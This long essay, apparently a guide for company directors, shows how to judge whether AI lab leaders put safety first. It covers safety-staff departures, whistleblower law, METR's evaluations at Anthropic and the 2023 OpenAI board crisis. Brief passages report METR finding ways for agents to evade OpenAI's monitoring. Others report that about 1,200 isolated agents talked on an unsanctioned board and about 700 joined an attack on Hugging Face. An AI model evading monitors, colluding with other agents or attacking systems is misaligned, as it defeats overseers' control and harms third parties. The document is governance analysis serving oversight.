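| Do our leaders take safety seriously? | When did a test result last change a launch date? When should one have done so but didn't? |
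| Did we test the last model enough? | Which planned tests did you shorten or skip, and who decided? |
| Can you raise concerns here? | What was the last concern you raised, with whom, and what happened next? |
| Are our safety reports honest? | Has anyone asked you to change a finding? Can I see both versions? |
| Do you trust the chief executive? | What has the chief executive told staff that you know to be wrong? |

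Each answer should include a date, the names of others who were there and, if possible, a document. Interviewers should also ask when leaders gave something up for the sake of safety, since otherwise a sincere leader can't get credit for it. A tester who was refused three more weeks to run a test may not know that another team had already run it, so the directors should hear the manager's reasons before they draw a conclusion.

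### Reading resignations at OpenAI in 2024

Researchers often change labs for ordinary reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that three members of Thinking Machines Lab's founding team returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A few departures from a safety team therefore mean little without a comparison to normal turnover.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 remained by August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). If normal turnover would have removed 10% of them in that time, the chance of losing 14 or more would be roughly one in three million.

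Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation, but that figure assumes each person decided independently. Kokotajlo, himself a critic of the company, said the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up." He also noted that some colleagues had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. But the end of the Superalignment team that May could also have pushed out people with no complaint about safety. A director could get an exact count of the departures from human resources, along with the turnover among researchers of similar rank who worked on products.

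Dismissals should be counted separately from resignations. The Decoder, citing Vox, listed at least seven safety-focused employees who left OpenAI in the months after November 2023, but OpenAI had fired two of them over alleged leaks.

Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, said publicly that he resigned because he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and because safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). The later reports of refused compute requests support his account. Kokotajlo also complained that communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced which research OpenAI published. Directors could test that claim by comparing the drafts researchers submitted with the published versions.

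Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, said when he left in May 2024 that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial." His statement is weak evidence against Leike's account, because OpenAI's exit terms at the time discouraged departing employees from criticizing the company.

### What silences or biases staff

At that time OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and not to reveal the promise. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. After Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then reported that he had signed company documents that contained the threat. OpenAI withdrew it and released most former employees from their promises.

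OpenAI says it never canceled anyone's vested shares. Even if that is true, the threat alone can keep people silent. Staff also depend on the company for chances to sell their shares, because it is private. When senators asked OpenAI to rule out excluding critics from these sales, it repeated that it would not cancel shares and did not answer the question.

The agreements also affected people outside the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a list of former employees who might be bound, noted that Beth Barnes, the head of research at the outside evaluator METR, reported being recently released. Until then, she was apparently not free to criticize a company that METR might have to assess. Any board that hires an evaluator should ask about such agreements.

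Confidentiality terms can make honest critics sound vague. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying such terms stopped them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories offered few details. Readers had fair reason to be cautious, but the directors could have released the signatories from their terms and asked for details.

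Loyalty and money can bias the staff who stay, many of whom signed a letter supporting Altman in 2023. People who leave have biases too. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both joined Anthropic (Fortune, 2024) and may have gained from OpenAI's troubles. But a researcher who sincerely thought OpenAI was careless might well choose a rival with a better reputation for safety. Their new jobs are a reason to check what they say against documents, but not to assume it is false.

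### A resignation that the chief executive agreed with

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a series of posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

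Coxon gave up his equity to leave (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*, Axios), so his sincerity is fairly easy to believe. Two colleagues still at Anthropic publicly backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Both kept their jobs after saying this, which is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates dissent.

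*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The two seem to have differed mainly over whether the danger justified staying in the race. A director can therefore learn little about Amodei's honesty from Coxon's posts, which only confirm a trade-off that Amodei had already defended in public. But Coxon also told Axios that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners." The directors should have asked him which corners Anthropic had cut, when, and who had decided.

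### Legal protection in 2026

The law protects some employees who report a danger, but only if they report it to the right people.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report, and to whom | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company | Contractors, most other staff, and disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators |
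| The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act, to the company or the authorities, and to the public in limited cases | Dangers that break no EU rule |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law and substantial dangers to the public, to managers, regulators or Congress | Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 |

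SB 53 also helps boards directly by requiring large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports and responses with their officers and directors every quarter. Developers must also give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

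The Securities and Exchange Commission can also reward staff who report that a company misled investors. If their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, they can receive 10–30% of the money collected. This might cover a false claim about safety testing in a prospectus, but not a decision to take more risk that the company was open about.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. The following July, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven AI companies to have published a full policy. Publishing the whole policy lets outsiders see whether it covers contractors and whether the chief executive reads the reports. Anthropic promised in the 2024 version of its safety framework to let staff report breaches anonymously, and not to use non-disparagement terms to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

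### The employees' letter on pacing

In July 2026, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 people had signed by the end of the month and more than 1,300 by September. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier," in case the world needs them. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the statement as a demand to slow down, which is more than the signatories requested.

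The letter's signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. An employee takes little risk by signing a letter the boss has signed, so it is poor evidence of dissent. The share of each lab's staff who signed, and the number who did so before their executives, would be more informative.

The personal comments beneath it are more useful. Schulman, by then at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that safety measures might not keep up with new models. A director at OpenAI could ask Carroll which measures had fallen behind and what the team had requested.

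### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, in which they denied wrongdoing and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

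OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information," and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). But it did not tell reporters which policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

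| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer | What a director should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job | His instructions, OpenAI's agreement with METR, and the messages |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | The material he shared, and what his managers approved |
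| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, she had asked for its removal, and she reported her mistake within minutes | The removal request, the access log and her message to the executive |

The denials on both sides are weak evidence, because either side could make them whether or not they were true. The researchers' details are slightly stronger evidence, because records could easily disprove them. OpenAI may have innocent reasons for not disclosing its own evidence, such as privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, but neither prevents the company from showing its file to the directors.

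That file should show who asked for the investigation, when, and what the researchers had recently said or written about safety. It should also include the policies as they stood on the day of each alleged violation. The letter said that during the Hugging Face investigation, policies "were being developed in real time." If so, the rule Korbak allegedly broke might not have existed when he acted, or he might have ignored one that everybody understood.

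The best test is how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things. Suppose its records show that 20 other people mishandled comparable information in the past two years. If it dismissed 17 of them, it was probably applying its usual standard, but if it gave 17 of them a warning, the directors should ask what was different about these three. The comparison should include OpenAI's 2024 dismissals. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported that OpenAI had fired two people, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher. He later said that the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. OpenAI disputed his account of why it fired him.

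The three researchers' views on slowing down were probably not the whole reason for any retaliation. Their letter credits Wang with coining the term "pacing," but OpenAI's chief scientist had also signed the July statement. The researchers' close contact with outsiders is a more plausible motive. If that was the motive, SB 53 may not help them, because it does not protect disclosures to an evaluator such as METR.

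OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, one of the groups that received the letter, could settle much of this with its own lawyer and a few weeks of work. It could not rely on the head of safety for a neutral account, because Korbak said the head of safety told him that OpenAI no longer trusted him (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Some directors may also be witnesses, since the letter says that board members supported Balesni's work. Those directors should give evidence to the review and let others run it.

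## What outside evaluators, auditors and courts can establish

Outside reviewers have no colleagues or jobs at the lab to protect, and they can verify practices, records and events, but only from what the lab shows them or a court obtains. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. They also learned that, when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs.

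Readers don't have to trust Altman to believe this, but it doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring those runs. Engineers may have overlooked them, or may have asked for the computing power and been refused. Only a refusal would be evidence of somebody's priorities. An outsider needs emails, budgets and witnesses to establish which happened, and even then has to infer the motive.

### The terms of an assessment

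The agreement between a lab and its evaluator largely determines what the evaluator can find. Suppose Moreau hires excellent biosecurity testers but asks them only whether the finished chatbot, with its filters on, refuses 200 dangerous requests. They could truthfully report that it does without learning that the safety team wanted six more weeks.

Seven terms of an evaluator's agreement with a lab matter most, and METR's agreements show how much they can vary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR then spent August to October 2026 assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

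| Term | Four-company pilot | Assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether AI agents inside the labs could start running without permission | Whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, and how much of that was due to AI |
| Access | Each lab's most capable internal model, and non-public information | Internal data and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models. Anthropic could decline requests |
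| Choice of questions | METR, which worked out the process with the labs | METR controlled the methods and conclusions |
| Payment | No fee | No fee, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Right to publish | The labs could not veto the public report | METR could freely share its main conclusions |
| Redaction | Labs could remove non-public facts about themselves. METR mentioned this only if it was highly relevant | Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose this, and whether its findings depended on it |
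| Who could end it | Any lab could leave without readers finding out | Anthropic, since its cooperation was voluntary |

METR acknowledged that a lab could leave the pilot silently, so readers can't tell whether a fifth one took part and withdrew. It also wrote that its reliance on good relations with the companies affected how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is reasonable, but if an evaluator is stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, its report will be too favorable to the companies.

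Evaluators need both good terms and the skill to use them, according to Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that testers who examine only the model may miss what it can do with better software around it, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

### METR inside Anthropic

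On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees received company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

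The assessment that METR published three weeks later had started in August, before this announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over 11 weeks. METR studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and staff's use of AI. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose in the previous period.

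| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. The estimates apply to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted another possible error in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress.

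METR could not use the unreleased models, but seeing their benchmark scores still made a real difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal scores rule out that argument. He also found it notable that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration.

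Comparing Anthropic's public and private statements is more useful for judging Amodei's sincerity than looking at the speed of its research, which is poor evidence because he had already said publicly that AI was helping to build its successors. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR was able to read. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

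The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out a doubt readers would have wanted to know about. That omission is a mildly bad sign about the company's candor. Still, a company determined to hide the doubt would hardly have given the private version to an evaluator that could publish its conclusions. The drafts would show who removed the doubt and what reason they gave.

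In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review can help a board judge whether Anthropic applies its own thresholds honestly, but it appeared on November 5, too late to affect any decision made in July.

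### Reading a redacted report

A redaction right is a company's contractual right to remove material from an evaluator's published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic used this right to remove "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

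Suppose that in 40 of 100 assessments, the company has removed evidence that the main conclusion depends on. If the evaluators can disclose the redactions, a careful reader needs to doubt only those 40 reports. Otherwise all 100 look alike, and the reader has to doubt every one. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where its argument is incomplete. For example, METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind this finding.

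Readers still have to trust METR's judgment about the missing evidence, because a second team cannot check the reasoning without the data. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and its staff partly disagreed about the results.

They also have to trust Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which is believable because detailed training results would be valuable to a competitor. But a commercially sensitive fact can also be embarrassing, and the company decides whether to remove it. An independent referee, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, could read each disputed passage and rule within a week. Labs would lose little if their redactions are honest.

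Anthropic's directors can ask to read the unredacted report, so they don't need an outside reviewer to read it for them. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask too. They can also request an outside review, but they had not yet done so for the August risk report when Mowshowitz reviewed it.

### Too close, too small and easy to remove

Soon after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do the job. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some lab staff. Gyges argued that many of these relationships would disqualify a financial auditor.

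METR is also less financially separate from AI labs than it first appears. It refuses fees but accepts free use of AI models, which would otherwise be expensive. Gyges traced $10 million of METR's recent funding to a program at RAND, which had received money from the foundation Coefficient Giving. That foundation's main donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

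Gyges's other two objections were that METR had only about 35 employees, against Anthropic's thousands, and that Anthropic could throw it out at any time.

METR can answer the complaint about size better than the others. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which would pay for a much larger staff. An assessor also needs fewer people than the company it assesses, as long as it can choose what to examine. Still, two and a half people can answer one or two questions well but cannot watch a whole lab.

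METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are the best evidence against the charge that METR is too close to the companies it evaluates, because a captured evaluator would be less likely to publish them. In May 2026, METR (2026) found Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research inadequate, and it later published an updated review that took account of changes the company planned to make. In November it said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration.

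METR's findings are not yet a hard test of the priorities of Anthropic's leaders. METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, which gave Anthropic no reason to delay anything. Investors who were about to buy Anthropic's shares may even have welcomed the news that it was improving its products twice as fast. A harder test would be a finding, published the week before a launch, that Anthropic should hold back a profitable model.

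METR cannot publish anything that would answer the objection about removal, because Anthropic controls access to the building. Anthropic could fix this by promising METR access for a fixed term, such as three years, and letting the trustees decide whether to end it early. If METR gave public notice within a day of losing access, Anthropic could not remove it quietly.

### Bank examiners and financial auditors

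Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large American banks. Like those examiners, the evaluators work inside the institution they examine, but their powers are very different.

| | METR at Anthropic | Bank examiners | A listed company's auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why they are there | Anthropic invited them | The law requires it | The law requires an audit, and the board's audit committee picks the firm |
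| Who pays | METR's donors | The regulator, partly from fees on banks | The company |
| If managers refuse a record | METR can report the refusal | The regulator can penalize the bank | The auditor can refuse to approve the accounts |
| What the public sees | Findings, after redactions | Very little, apart from formal penalties | A signed opinion |

Examiners who have legal powers may not use them. Federal examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency were working inside Wells Fargo while its employees opened fake accounts. In January 2010 the agency's staff asked Carrie Tolstedt about more than 700 whistleblower complaints concerning sales incentives. She replied that the bank's culture encouraged people to complain and that it dealt with the complaints properly. The agency's 2017 review of its own performance found no record that the examiners had then investigated the cause.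 Tolstedt told the bank's directors about the 230 dismissals five years after the agency questioned her.

Financial auditing offers more detailed lessons about independence, most of them learned from Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting, so an auditor who upset the managers could have cost the firm both. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed several things:

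- Audit firms may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.
- The partner in charge of an audit has to hand it over after five years.
- A company generally cannot be audited by a firm if its new finance chief worked on that audit within the past year.
- Executives break the law if they mislead or pressure an auditor.
- A new public board inspects the audit firms themselves.

Labs could adopt versions of all these rules without waiting for Congress. The first might cause trouble for Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, because Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner and helps clients use Claude. The rule about new jobs would matter for METR, whose staff have the skills labs want to hire. Nobody inspects the AI evaluators, so outsiders can't easily tell whether one of them does careless work.

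The reforms did not make audits reliable. In 2023 the new board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46% of the audits inspected. The inspectors tend to choose riskier audits, so audits overall are probably better than that. But an AI evaluator with weaker rights and a harder subject is unlikely to do better than an accounting firm.

AI evaluators also lack agreed rules to check against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, warned that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Labs do not make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could find true or false, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants labs to publish more of their underlying evidence so that standards can develop. For now, an auditor can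 confirm that a lab ran the tests it promised but has no agreed way to certify that the model is safe.

### The White House Accord

Many more labs will soon have outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Anthropic said the accord includes a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators." Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

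A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract, a month before anyone has to say which standards the auditor will apply. The choice between auditors and evaluators also allows for very different checks. A lab could pass an audit that confirms managers signed every required form, yet fail an evaluation that finds its model can help someone make a pathogen.

The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline does not break the law. Falsely telling investors that it had met the deadline would be riskier. Neither deadline determines how much the auditor may see or what the public will learn.

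Hiring an auditor will therefore reveal little about any leader's priorities, since all six companies have agreed to do it and the White House is watching. The contracts could reveal more. In January, journalists and investors can ask each company for the seven terms in the first table. Directors can ask before their company signs the contract, while they can still change it.

### When the lab cannot refuse

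When access is voluntary, the lab decides how much to give. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. The company declined on December 4, 2026, because publication could help other developers. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

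The first refusal is weak evidence, because a company that gives secrets to one legislature will soon get similar requests from others. A second refusal would be harder to explain, since the offer of confidentiality addresses much of Anthropic's stated concern. But Byrne's committee has little practical power over an American company. Mowshowitz would like the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested. A subpoena legally requires people to hand over documents or testify, and they can be punished for defying it.

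Lawsuits can uncover more than outside evaluators can, because they come with legal powers that evaluators lack. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must give the other relevant evidence, a party can demand documents and written answers, and question witnesses under oath. A company that expects a lawsuit must also keep its relevant records, and a court can punish it for destroying them.

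California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. METR's investigation in August had already found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The lawsuit could also reveal what people at OpenAI knew beforehand.

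To show that the attack was foreseeable, the state would want earlier warnings about agents escaping from tests, requests for stronger barriers, and the answers to those requests. The same records would reveal a leader's priorities. Suppose an engineer proposed in May to cut the test agents off from the internet, estimating ten days of work, and an executive replied that the schedule did not allow it. A court would then have written evidence of the risk, the time needed to reduce it, and the executive's decision. If the emails instead show that nobody imagined such an attack, the failure was incompetence. If the executive approved the work and the engineers did it badly, the leader's priorities may have been fine.

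Witnesses under oath have more reason to tell the truth than chief executives speaking on stage, because lying under oath is a crime. But a witness can say "I don't recall" at little risk, as Enron's directors and officers often did. Testimony is most useful when lawyers can show the witness a document, as they did with both men in Musk's case against OpenAI.

The California case will probably be slow. Musk's case took about two years to reach trial. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, and OpenAI can ask the court to dismiss it before handing over much evidence. Discovery covers only what is relevant to the claims, usually excludes confidential legal advice, and often takes place under an order that keeps company secrets from the public.

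OpenAI could settle by paying a penalty and admitting nothing, which could keep the evidence hidden for good. The state can prevent that by making publication a condition of the settlement. When American states settled with the tobacco industry in 1998, the companies had to open millions of pages of internal documents to the public, and researchers still use them to study what the executives knew.

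## The OpenAI board and Sam Altman: a decision worked through

Three of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023 testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, and so did Altman. Outsiders can now see much of what the directors knew, how well they checked it and why their decision lasted only five days.

### A board with just enough votes

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET. The nonprofit governed all of OpenAI's activities, and the independent directors owned no shares, as OpenAI (2023) explained when it announced Altman's departure. Four votes were enough to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Microsoft had invested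 $13 billion but had no vote.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In his sworn pretrial testimony, posted online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. After several directors left in 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors had the four votes needed for a majority.

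### What the directors learned for themselves

Some of the directors' best evidence came from their own dealings with Altman. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but Toner's account supports hers. The omission is only weak evidence against Altman, because OpenAI's staff saw ChatGPT as a modest preview of existing technology, and he may have thought the board did not need to know.

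The OpenAI Startup Fund was a more serious matter. It invested in young AI companies. Its name suggested that OpenAI owned it, but Altman was the legal owner. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in 2025 that the directors worked this out over several months, after one of them overheard a remark at a dinner party. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that Altman did not profit from it. Even so, directors cannot judge a possible conflict of interest they have not been told about.

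Hagey also reported that Altman told the board a safety panel had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. This was probably the directors' strongest evidence, because Toner had checked a specific statement against a record. The statement was about a safety check, so it bears on Altman's priorities as well as his honesty. But Altman may have been repeating a subordinate's mistake, so the board needed to find out what his staff had told him.

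In October 2023, Toner co-wrote the CSET report on costly signals, which criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported removing her. According to The New York Times, Altman told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley denied when they asked her. An honest chief executive could reasonably object to the report, so Altman's anger about it is weak evidence about his priorities. Misrepresenting one director's views to another would be dishonest, and the directors could check whether he had done so by talking to each other.

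### Sutskever's memos and Murati's material

That autumn Sutskever described his own concerns to the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), he also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence." He wrote a second memo, which criticized Brockman.

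Sutskever sent the memo on Altman only to the three independent directors, using a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the board's discussions] disappear."

Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever also repeated claims that he had heard only from her. For example, he wrote that Altman's previous employer, the startup investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behavior. That claim came from a conversation between Murati and another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also never asked Brockman about Murati's claim that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, and testified that it "didn't occur to me" to do so.

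The memo's main safety claim concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided the model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed new models before release. She checked with Jason Kwon, a senior executive who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that she testified that Altman's statement was untrue.

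Sutskever included Murati's screenshots about this but did not speak to Kwon. He testified that he did not know whether the panel had reviewed the model, and he realized in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review. The board therefore had fairly good evidence that Altman had misreported the lawyers' view, weaker evidence that he wanted to avoid the review, and no proof from Sutskever that OpenAI had skipped it.

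| Claim | Best evidence in November 2023 | Kind of evidence | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody told the board about ChatGPT's launch | The directors' own experience | First-hand | Mainly honesty |
| Altman owned the startup fund | Answers the directors got from OpenAI, which the fund's legal papers could confirm | First-hand, with documents available | Honesty |
| Altman overstated the safety approvals for GPT-4 | What he told the board, and the panel's approvals | First-hand and documents | Both honesty and safety priorities |
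| Altman misreported legal advice on reviewing GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's account and screenshots | Documents, with hearsay from Sutskever | Both |
| Altman misrepresented McCauley's view of Toner | What the directors told one another | First-hand | Honesty |
| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how he would run the company | Sutskever's memory | First-hand | Honesty |
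| Y Combinator pushed Altman out | Lightcap's remarks, by way of Murati and Sutskever | Hearsay | Honesty |

Most of this evidence concerns Altman's honesty and suggests that he told people what suited him at the time. None of it shows that he overruled safety staff to meet a launch date, although the two claims about safety reviews were a good reason to check whether he had.

### Five days in November

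The board dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, and removed Brockman as chairman. It announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," but gave no example. Murati became interim chief executive, and Brockman quit in protest.

According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors received reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup." Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification. According to Hagey, they felt unable to give one, partly because they did not want to reveal that Murati had supplied much of their evidence.

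Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. But *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* described evidence from the trial that she privately supported the board's decision at first while discussing with Altman how he might return. Either way, the directors had put her in charge without making sure she would defend their decision.

Over the weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, because the nonprofit's duty was to humanity rather than to the company's survival, but it was a terrible argument to make to people whose jobs were at stake.

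The directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever did not know which side had raised the idea. He opposed it and remembered Toner as the most supportive director. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger might have been a sensible rescue plan, but to anyone who already suspected the directors of favoring Anthropic, the talks were further evidence of bias.

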